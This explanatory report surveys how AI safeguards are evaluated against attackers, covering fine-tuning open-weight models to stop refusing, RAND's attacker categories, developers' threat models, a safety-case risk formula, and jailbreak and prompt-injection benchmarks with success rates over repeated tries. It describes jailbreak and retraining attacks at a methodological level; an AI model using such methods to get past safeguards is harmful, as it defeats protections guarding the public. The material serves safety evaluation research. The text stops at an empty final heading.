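A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer screen requests, ban users or recall copies. The strongest attacker is then someone who uses the best available methods to retrain the model for harm.

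OpenAI tried to simulate the strongest attacker before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing, which reduced its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

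The retrained model improved substantially in biology. On one of OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model with unreleased weights, but it scored lower than o3 on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level either. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

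The study assumed the safeguards would fail and measured how dangerous the model would be without them. That approach makes sense for a model with released weights, but the result still depends on the testers, and a better-prepared attacker might get more dangerous capabilities from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the worst case because their specialist datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed before training.

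Their worst case also has an upper limit, since they assumed that the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is reasonable because an attacker who could do so would have little need for gpt-oss. Even evaluators who assume the strongest attacker therefore have to decide which attackers are relevant.

### Resistance measured in training steps

Some researchers try to build models that resist retraining by an attacker who wants to restore a dangerous ability. They usually report how much of this adversarial training a model withstands. Attackers could undo most earlier safeguards of this kind within a few hundred training steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a batch of text.

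In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They removed documents that contained terms related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They then retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about these subjects, and their other abilities had not suffered. Models protected by circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful topics, lost their protection quickly, even when retrained on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

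The number of steps means little without the amount of text in each one. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 passages, each up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) long, so the whole attack could cover at most

$$10{,}000 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 \approx 328 \text{ million tokens}.$$

They report 305 million. Another team could run 10,000 steps with smaller batches and claim the same number for a much weaker test.

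Like the 30 minutes in a TL-30 rating, a figure of 10,000 steps shows how long testers tried and failed to restore the knowledge, using one training method and one set of texts. An attacker with better texts or a better method might need far fewer steps. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with putting the relevant information in the prompt.

Running 10,000 steps also takes little work. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, this costs about $100, roughly a ten-thousandth of a million-dollar budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra, but they think good training texts would be harder to obtain. The public collection they used has 24,453 documents, and producing it and its tests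 cost more than $200,000. An evaluator estimating the cost of an attack should therefore include the price of the data as well as the training steps.

The figure is still useful for comparing defences under the same attack. Filtering withstood the attack more than ten times as long as the best earlier methods, though only on small models and multiple-choice tests. A developer of a more capable model could not assume the same result. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

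### Whether worst-case tests can tell systems apart

Critics object that a strong enough attacker breaks almost everything, which leaves a buyer with no way to choose. Suppose an evaluator allows the attacker an effort $B$. With $A$ again standing for all the attacks that would work on a system and $c(a)$ for the effort each one takes, the system is secure against this attacker only if

$$\min_{a \in A} c(a) > B.$$

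If $B$ has no limit, a system fails as soon as it has any working attack, however long the attack takes. Nasr and colleagues are slightly less strict. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computing power than current technology can provide, but not if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. Many real attackers have resources between those two limits.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting how much effort each successful attack took, not only that the defence was broken. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries to hijack the undefended model, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard was clearly the stronger defence on this measure, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

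The verdict also leaves out how well the defence works against ordinary attackers. In the competition, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, but only 0.4% did with MELON. A company that mostly faces casual attackers might find that reduction useful, even though MELON fails against an expert. But on one setting of GPT-5, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

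Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that researchers therefore spend too much effort on unrealistic ones. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

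They also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt. In research papers, the target is usually a single model that answers immediately. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image-recognition services work less well than research papers claim, partly because of common mistakes in testing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor freely query it.

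Apruzzese and colleagues want evaluators to consider the resources an attack requires, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Ranking defences by query counts, like those for PIGuard, can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the hours an attacker would need. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

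Their evidence has a gap, which they partly concede when they say they cannot yet prove their claim. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, that page would not have been in the sample.

Gradients also matter less for language models than the title suggests. Nasr and colleagues used them against only one of the 12 defences and generally recommend other methods. The most successful attackers in their study were people typing text, which needs no research equipment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about malware, where an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work. The argument about effort still applies, because most people who misuse a chatbot will not spend days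 studying its defences.

### Whether weak attackers can borrow strong attacks

Even if few attackers can devise a strong attack, many weaker ones can copy it once it is published. An evaluation that tests only against today's typical attacker may therefore soon be out of date.

This has already happened with models whose weights are public. Wallace and colleagues note that people have posted "uncensored" versions of many open models, which anyone can download without knowing how to retrain one. Even if corrupting a model took 10,000 training steps and an expensive dataset, once one person had done it and posted the result, the next attacker would need no training steps at all. In a certifier's terms, identification might take a lot of effort, but exploitation would take almost none. This depends largely on what the first attacker shares, and OpenAI kept its retrained models private and described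 its methods only in outline.

Borrowing a published attack is less reliable against a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can block the attack or ban the accounts that use it. An attack tuned to one task also may not work on another.

Attackers also don't use every technique available to them. Gradient attacks had been public for about nine years when Apruzzese and colleagues examined their sample of phishing pages, yet the researchers found no sign that anyone was using such attacks. The old tricks still worked, so criminals had little reason to learn new ones. This offers developers little reassurance, because a defence that stops the old tricks gives attackers a reason to learn new ones. The case for assuming the strongest attacker is best when a model's weights are public, because everyone can then use an attack that one person finds, and the developer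 cannot undo it.

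## The view that the attacker should come from a threat model

A developer who keeps a model's weights on its own servers can choose which attackers to plan for, and planning for the strongest is expensive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider what a company would have to do to keep its research methods from the most capable spy agencies. The measures include isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that protected everything this way would get much less research done.

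Supporters of threat modelling first ask who would attack, what they want, and what they could do if they succeeded. They then protect against the attackers whose success would matter. Unlike the Common Criteria's scoring table, a threat model has to include motivation, because most people who could misuse an AI model don't want to.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers build threat models. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how a model might contribute to it, or start with what a model can do and ask who might misuse it. The relevant attacker depends on the harm. The Forum's examples pair known chemical weapons with people of low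 or moderate skill, and new biological weapons with highly skilled people. This makes sense because novices could do little with a new weapon and trained chemists need little help with a known one.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The best-known set of attackers for weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024). It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

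| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional but opportunistic | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major hacking infrastructure |
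| OC4, standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from varied professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two together because stopping either takes about the same investment, though some of the measures differ.

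Each category has a matching security level. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop OC1 attacks, and so on. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

To decide which measures belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help attackers steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND started by placing defences against each method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. SL2 requires the company to keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, and SL5 requires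 eight layers and a storage network with no outside connection. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the products then available.

The levels let a company and a regulator discuss the same attacker, even if they disagree about whether to defend against it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an asset from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide whether the asset is worth that protection. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its research methods if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

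RAND warns that a company can underestimate how many attackers would use a flaw if it considers only what the flaw costs to buy or develop. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state service that already has it can use it again for very little. Certifiers face the same problem when they give points for the time it takes to develop an attack, because a state may have spent that time years ago on another target.

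The feasibility scores also describe a single operation. The chance that at least one operation succeeds grows with the number of operations, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though against many targets. A threat model should therefore include the number of attackers as well as their strength.

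The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's upper levels, which cover the attackers whose methods the public knows least about, therefore rest on much weaker evidence than its lower ones.

### Which attackers developers plan for

Most leading developers publish a framework listing the dangerous capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds for cyberattacks as of February 2026. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would help a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The thresholds listed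 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe no attacker. Meta's instead describes a target, such as a corporate network with every update installed, that a model could break into from start to finish without human help.

The frameworks focus on people with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but concedes that they could do great harm. The argument about norms is weak for a state like North Korea, which spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations by one estimate that RAND cites. The argument that these groups gain less from AI is stronger, but it weakens as models improve, because a model that can find unknown flaws would also help experts.

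Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (replaced in February 2026), shows in more detail how one developer chose its attacker. The report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assumes an attacker who has a basic background in science or engineering and needs dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Anthropic left out of its main analysis threats that need only a short exchange with the model and threats from weapons its classifiers don't cover. It considered both less likely, but said its protection against them was weaker.

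Anthropic then listed seven ways such a person might get help. The attacker might use a public jailbreak, discover one, buy one, exploit an account with fewer restrictions, steal the weights, use weights that someone else has stolen and shared, or ask questions that look harmless. Anthropic considered public jailbreaks by far the most important. It expected effective universal ones to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", because it could find and block them quickly.

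How much this helps depends on whether the attacker needs advice throughout the project. An attacker who has access one day in ten still gets seven days over ten weeks, enough to ask dozens of questions. A person who could collect all the answers at once would lose little by waiting. Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty and added that most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse.

Anthropic claimed only that "the vast majority of attackers" would find stealing model weights very challenging. The security standard in version 2.2 excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, which RAND would place in OC4 or OC5. A developer might exclude them because a state with its own weapons programme gains little from a chatbot's advice. But a state that stole the weights could leak them, and a novice could then use the model without any safeguards, so excluding states from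 the threat model for theft also affects the threat model for misuse by novices. Anthropic considered this route unlikely because someone would have to share the stolen model widely without the company noticing and shutting it down.

### What the EU and the UK ask for

Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Under Measure 6.1, developers set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their security measures are meant to protect against. The goal has to cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It also has to take into account the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. Developers can decide whether to include state attackers,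 but they cannot plan only for amateurs.

For misuse, the code's appendix on model evaluations says testers should get at least as much out of a model as the actors in the relevant scenario realistically could. Testers who only typed questions into a chat window would not meet this standard if the scenario involved someone who could write software around the model or retrain it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* in February 2025. The principles set out five steps for a developer. It states what the safeguards must achieve, including which threat actor they must stop, and from doing what. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and explains why all this is enough. Under these principles, a developer that reports a red team's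 failure must also say which threat actor the red team represented.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could follow the five steps to produce a number. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper is for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

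First, the developer sets a limit on how much expected harm the model may add. Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need to make. Members of a red team try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each member showing how many requests that person has got past the safeguards after a given number of hours.

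Account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer measures them separately. When testers do something that would get them banned, the developer lets them continue but adds hours to the total. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for tricks that would be illegal to test.

The developer also has to account for fixes to the safeguards. In normal use, it would update them every 24 hours, which might be too slow to affect a tester who finds a universal jailbreak and finishes the whole list in an afternoon. A novice, however, could use only a few answers a day before having to do the practical work, so during the test the developer also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests.

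Next, the developer estimates how many attackers would put up with the extra work. Let $N$ be the number of attempts a year and $D$ the average damage if one succeeds. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt lasting $t$ hours succeeds, and $f(t)$ the distribution of how long attackers are willing to continue. The expected damage per year is

$$R = N D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt.$$

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

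Safeguards enter through $p(t)$. Suppose an attacker using the unprotected model would make $Q$ requests an hour, and that getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes $E(r)$ extra hours. Then

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches that chance $E(r)$ hours later. Some attackers will have given up by then. The red team supplies $E(r)$, and experts have to estimate most of the other inputs, partly from tests of what the unprotected model can do.

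### An example with invented numbers

Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year. Without the model, 0.5% would succeed, or 0.1 a year. With the unprotected model, 5% would succeed, or 1 a year. The developer will accept at most 0.3 additional successes a year and counts every success as equally damaging.

Suppose also that nobody succeeds within the first two weeks, and that the share of attackers who continue for at least $h$ hours after that is $e^{-h/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average extra time. Each attacker needs one universal jailbreak, which takes $E$ hours to find and then works for every request. The safeguards therefore delay every chance of success by $E$ hours, and only a fraction $e^{-E/\tau}$ of attackers persist that much longer. The number of successes the model adds each year is

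$$1 \times e^{-E/\tau} - 0.1.$$

The table shows the result for different values of $E$ and $\tau$.

| Hours to find a jailbreak ($E$) | Added successes a year if $\tau$ = 100 hours | if $\tau$ = 200 hours | if $\tau$ = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

For 400 hours of work and the least persistent attackers, the formula gives a negative number. Such attackers would do better to ignore the model, so the table shows zero.

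In the middle column, a developer whose red team needs 200 hours can release the model, with 0.27 added successes a year. If real attackers need only 100 hours, the figure is 0.51 and the developer should not have released it. The result depends only on the ratio of $E$ to $\tau$, so doubling the red team's hours makes no difference if the estimate of attackers' persistence also doubles. The developer can measure the hours but has to guess the persistence. Real attackers may also vary more in persistence than this formula assumes. A delay of 200 hours would hardly deter a few who would continue for a year, and they are the most likely to succeed.

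The table keeps the two starting figures, 0.1 and 1, fixed to show the effect of the delay alone. In the full model, more persistent attackers would also succeed more often, with or without safeguards.

If someone publishes the jailbreak, $E$ falls to nearly zero and the added risk rises to 0.9, three times the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would. The developer in their paper promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing that risk will exceed the limit. In one simulation with illustrative settings, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to use it. The method does not suit harms that take only a few days or a few requests, because the damage would be done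 before the developer could respond.

### Convenient attackers and guessed numbers

Critics can object that a developer who chooses its own attacker will choose one it can beat. A red team might show that a novice with $30,000 would give up, which tells us little about a trained biologist with $50,000. Clymer and colleagues address this by requiring the safety case to justify the choice of attacker. The developer must show that the model could not raise risk above the limit except by helping novices along the chosen route. The proposed evidence is expert judgement about capability test results, which gives critics something specific to dispute, but the developer still chooses the experts.

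Outside review would be a better check if the reviewers could see the threat model. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop, but kept the details of its threat models out of the published report. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the easiest routes to a weapon, but without those details most readers have to trust both the developer's choice of attacker and its choice of reviewers. A regulator with access to the details could challenge the choice of attacker without making them public.

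A developer can also test against several attackers. RAND's five categories make it harder to hide a convenient choice of attacker, because a company that claims SL3 is openly saying it does not expect to stop a determined state. Anthropic's seven routes do something similar for misuse, though they all end with the same kind of attacker.

Safety margins can compensate for some of the guesswork about attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try much harder than the red team. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at jailbreaking than the average novice, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer.

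A margin in one number doesn't protect against errors in another. Suppose, in the invented example, that skilled testers find a jailbreak in 100 hours where a novice would need 200. If the developer assumes that attackers continue for an extra 100 hours on average, it calculates 0.27 and releases the model. If attackers actually continue for an extra 400 hours on average, the true figure is 0.51, even though the red team was twice as fast as the attackers it represented. The developer could add a margin to every estimate, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too many margins would amount to "crying wolf" and place needless burdens on companies.

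Estimates of skill also go out of date. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, predicts that AI models will make attackers with few resources more capable. RAND's OC1 attacker will still have $1,000 and a few days, but may be able to do what once took a professional several weeks. A threat model that describes attackers by their budget therefore needs regular revision, even if the attackers and budgets stay the same.

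Developers disagree about whether to put numbers on such guesses. Anthropic declined to, saying that no solid real-world statistics exist for this risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who do give numbers often get them from experts rather than historical data. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is usually more useful than none. They are right at least that the calculation shows which guess matters most. In the example, better evidence about how long would-be attackers persist would do more to settle the decision than another thousand hours of red-teaming.

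Products are harder to compare when developers test against different attackers, even if each attacker is well chosen. If one developer reports that its safeguards stop novices and another reports that its safeguards stop trained biologists for a week, a buyer cannot tell whose are stronger, because the red teams had different skills, worked for different lengths of time and made different requests.

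## The view that every system should face the same fixed test

Supporters of fixed tests want products to be comparable, so they test every system against the same attacker, even if that attacker doesn't closely resemble anyone in the real world. They do the same for successive versions of one system. Otherwise, if 10% of attacks worked on last year's model and 5% work on this year's, the drop could mean either that the safeguards improved or that the second red team was less skilled.

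Developers' own reports rarely allow comparisons between different companies' models. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't use that to compare either model with a rival's. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, makes this complaint in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announces a ranking of models from several developers.

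An evaluator can run the same attacks on every system, or fix the testers' working time and let them choose their attacks. An evaluator can also fix the number of tries and count how often at least one succeeds.

### The same attacks for every model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) sets out FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist readily available jailbreaks. The standard covers five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and usually adapted them because developers tend to block the exact published versions. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 are additions, such as an invented persona, a change of format or a scripted follow-up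 question.

The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The team left out adaptive attacks that search for weaknesses in a live model, because they cost too much to run at this scale.

The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each area. To save money, it first ran each attack on 8 requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. It then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per area with the same cutoff, and ran those that passed on all 72. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in an area. Three automated judges rated whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer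 counted only if it passed all three.

The team ran the test on flagship models from four developers in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
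| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The test conditions differed slightly, and the main difference disadvantaged the models that did best. The team first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, and ran the other two at their highest setting.

Attacker strength still varied when the set of techniques was fixed. The expert's attacks and the random ones used the same 67 techniques, but on Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The models ranked in the same order under both kinds of attack.

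Many working attacks could exist even though the tests found none. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million, as many as 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning, so it depends on the size of the test. If twice as many attacks had failed, the formula would have given roughly twice the amount.

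The dollar figures also change with the method. FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24, its total spending divided by the number found. A second method gives $206. It assumes an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and pays to confirm that it is reliable, and it discounts near-duplicates. If that attacker skips the cheap first screening, the cost rises to $954. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's weakest area by the first method, but by the second they are the most expensive of the four areas where a jailbreak was found. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and Timm and colleagues present the figures as a relative measure of difficulty, not as prices.

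The judges' errors affect some areas more than others. People who checked 600 answers found that the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. With that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the passing score. In biology the judges missed 33%, so such a jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. It can't be the full explanation, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. All four services also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered.

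The comparison between models is more reliable, because the judges missed similar shares of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. People also read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two developers whose models did best, and found no successful jailbreaks.

A buyer should still not choose a model on this test alone. All 360 requests are harmful, so a system that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

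### The drop in safety under attack

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a draft benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics. It measures how much jailbreaks worsen a model's behaviour. The team sends a model 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, then sends them again after applying a set of known jailbreak tactics to each one. If $s_{\text{plain}}$ and $s_{\text{attacked}}$ are the shares of answers that an automated judge finds acceptable, the resilience gap is

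$$G = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Across 39 models that accept text, the average score fell from 79.89% without an attack to 60.07% under attack. According to MLCommons, every model scored lower under attack. On the benchmark's five-grade scale, 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade. MLCommons tested only models with public weights and did not name them, so buyers can't use these results to choose a model.

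A small gap can also mean that a model was unsafe to begin with. The gap was 6 points for sexual content and 26 for hate, but under attack the models still gave more unacceptable answers about sexual content than about hate. A model that complied with every harmful request would have no gap. Buyers therefore need both scores as well as the difference.

The score under attack is an average over tactics, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that including weak tactics reduces the measured effect, and they do not present the grade as an assessment of risk. FAR.AI's count of reliable jailbreaks is closer to what an attacker cares about.

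The judge is a further problem. On attacked versions of a 921-item sample, it accepted 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and rejected 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If $v$ is the true share of unacceptable answers, a model's expected score is

$$0.703(1-v) + 0.171v = 0.703 - 0.532v.$$

This formula still ranks models correctly, because the score falls steadily as $v$ rises. But under it no model could average above 70.3%, and the models averaged 79.89% on the plain prompts, so the judge must have rejected fewer acceptable answers there. If its error rates on the sample held for the whole attacked test, the average of 60.07% on that test would mean that about 81% of the answers were acceptable, and much of the gap between the two averages would come from the judge. Goel and colleagues concede that the judge is not accurate enough for a full release, but argue that its signal is stable enough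 to grade models. That is plausible for comparing one model with another, but less so for measuring the size of the gap.

### The same number of working days

A laboratory can spend the same number of days testing a router and a smart lock, even though the two call for different attacks. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), takes this approach. The organisation that runs a certification scheme first assesses the risks in its field. It then decides what attack potential a product should resist at each of the EU assurance levels it uses (basic, substantial or high). Finally, it chooses the evaluation tasks and sets the time for them.

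The time limit applies to the evaluator, not the attacker. EN 17640 includes rules for calculating attack potential, and evaluators must judge whether an attacker of the assumed strength could defeat the product. A laboratory can therefore report an attack that would take longer than the test, as in smartcard certification.

Manufacturers benefit because they know in advance how much work the evaluation will involve. But a complicated product gets a shallower search than a simple one in the same number of days. According to a note in the standard, a fixed-time scheme is also unlikely to cover attackers with Moderate or High attack potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match them. Fixed time therefore suits ordinary connected devices better than bank cards, which must resist the strongest attackers on that scale.

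Each scheme also sets its own time limits, so two certificates are comparable only if they come from the same scheme or from schemes with similar limits. Even within one scheme, ten days of evaluation is a harder test when a more skilled laboratory does the work. EN 17640 deals with this by describing the competence evaluators need for each task and leaving the details to the scheme. A developer that gives every model the same number of red-team hours has the same problem, because a more skilled red team makes those hours a harder test.

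### The same number of tries

Some evaluators report how often attackers succeed after different numbers of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection against a 2025 model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 tries and 63% with 100. The model therefore looks much more secure to a reader who sees only the single-try figure than to one who sees only the 100-try figure.

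Nobody can calculate the later figures from the first. Suppose a test has $n$ scenarios and each try in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is then, on average,

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If every $p_i$ were 4.7%, attackers would succeed 38% of the time with 10 tries and 99% with 100. The measured curve rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. In an extreme case, if attacks always worked in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would stay at 5% however many tries the attacker had. If another system had the same 5% success rate on the first try, but the chance was equal in every scenario, an attack would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

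The curve also depends on how people use the model. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards.

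Comparing models' attack success rates is misleading unless each model faced the same number of tries. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for several models on one test. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. Sol would look far more secure than Muse Spark if its single-try rate of 3.1% were compared with Muse Spark's 15-try rate. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 tries was 2.0%, lower than Sol's after one.

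Buyers can rarely make such comparisons from developers' own documents. VentureBeat compared developers' reporting in 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no figures for repeated attempts.

A published curve lets readers choose the attacker that concerns them. An attacker who can hide instructions on thousands of web pages gets many tries, while one who loses an account after each attempt gets few.

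### Training for the test

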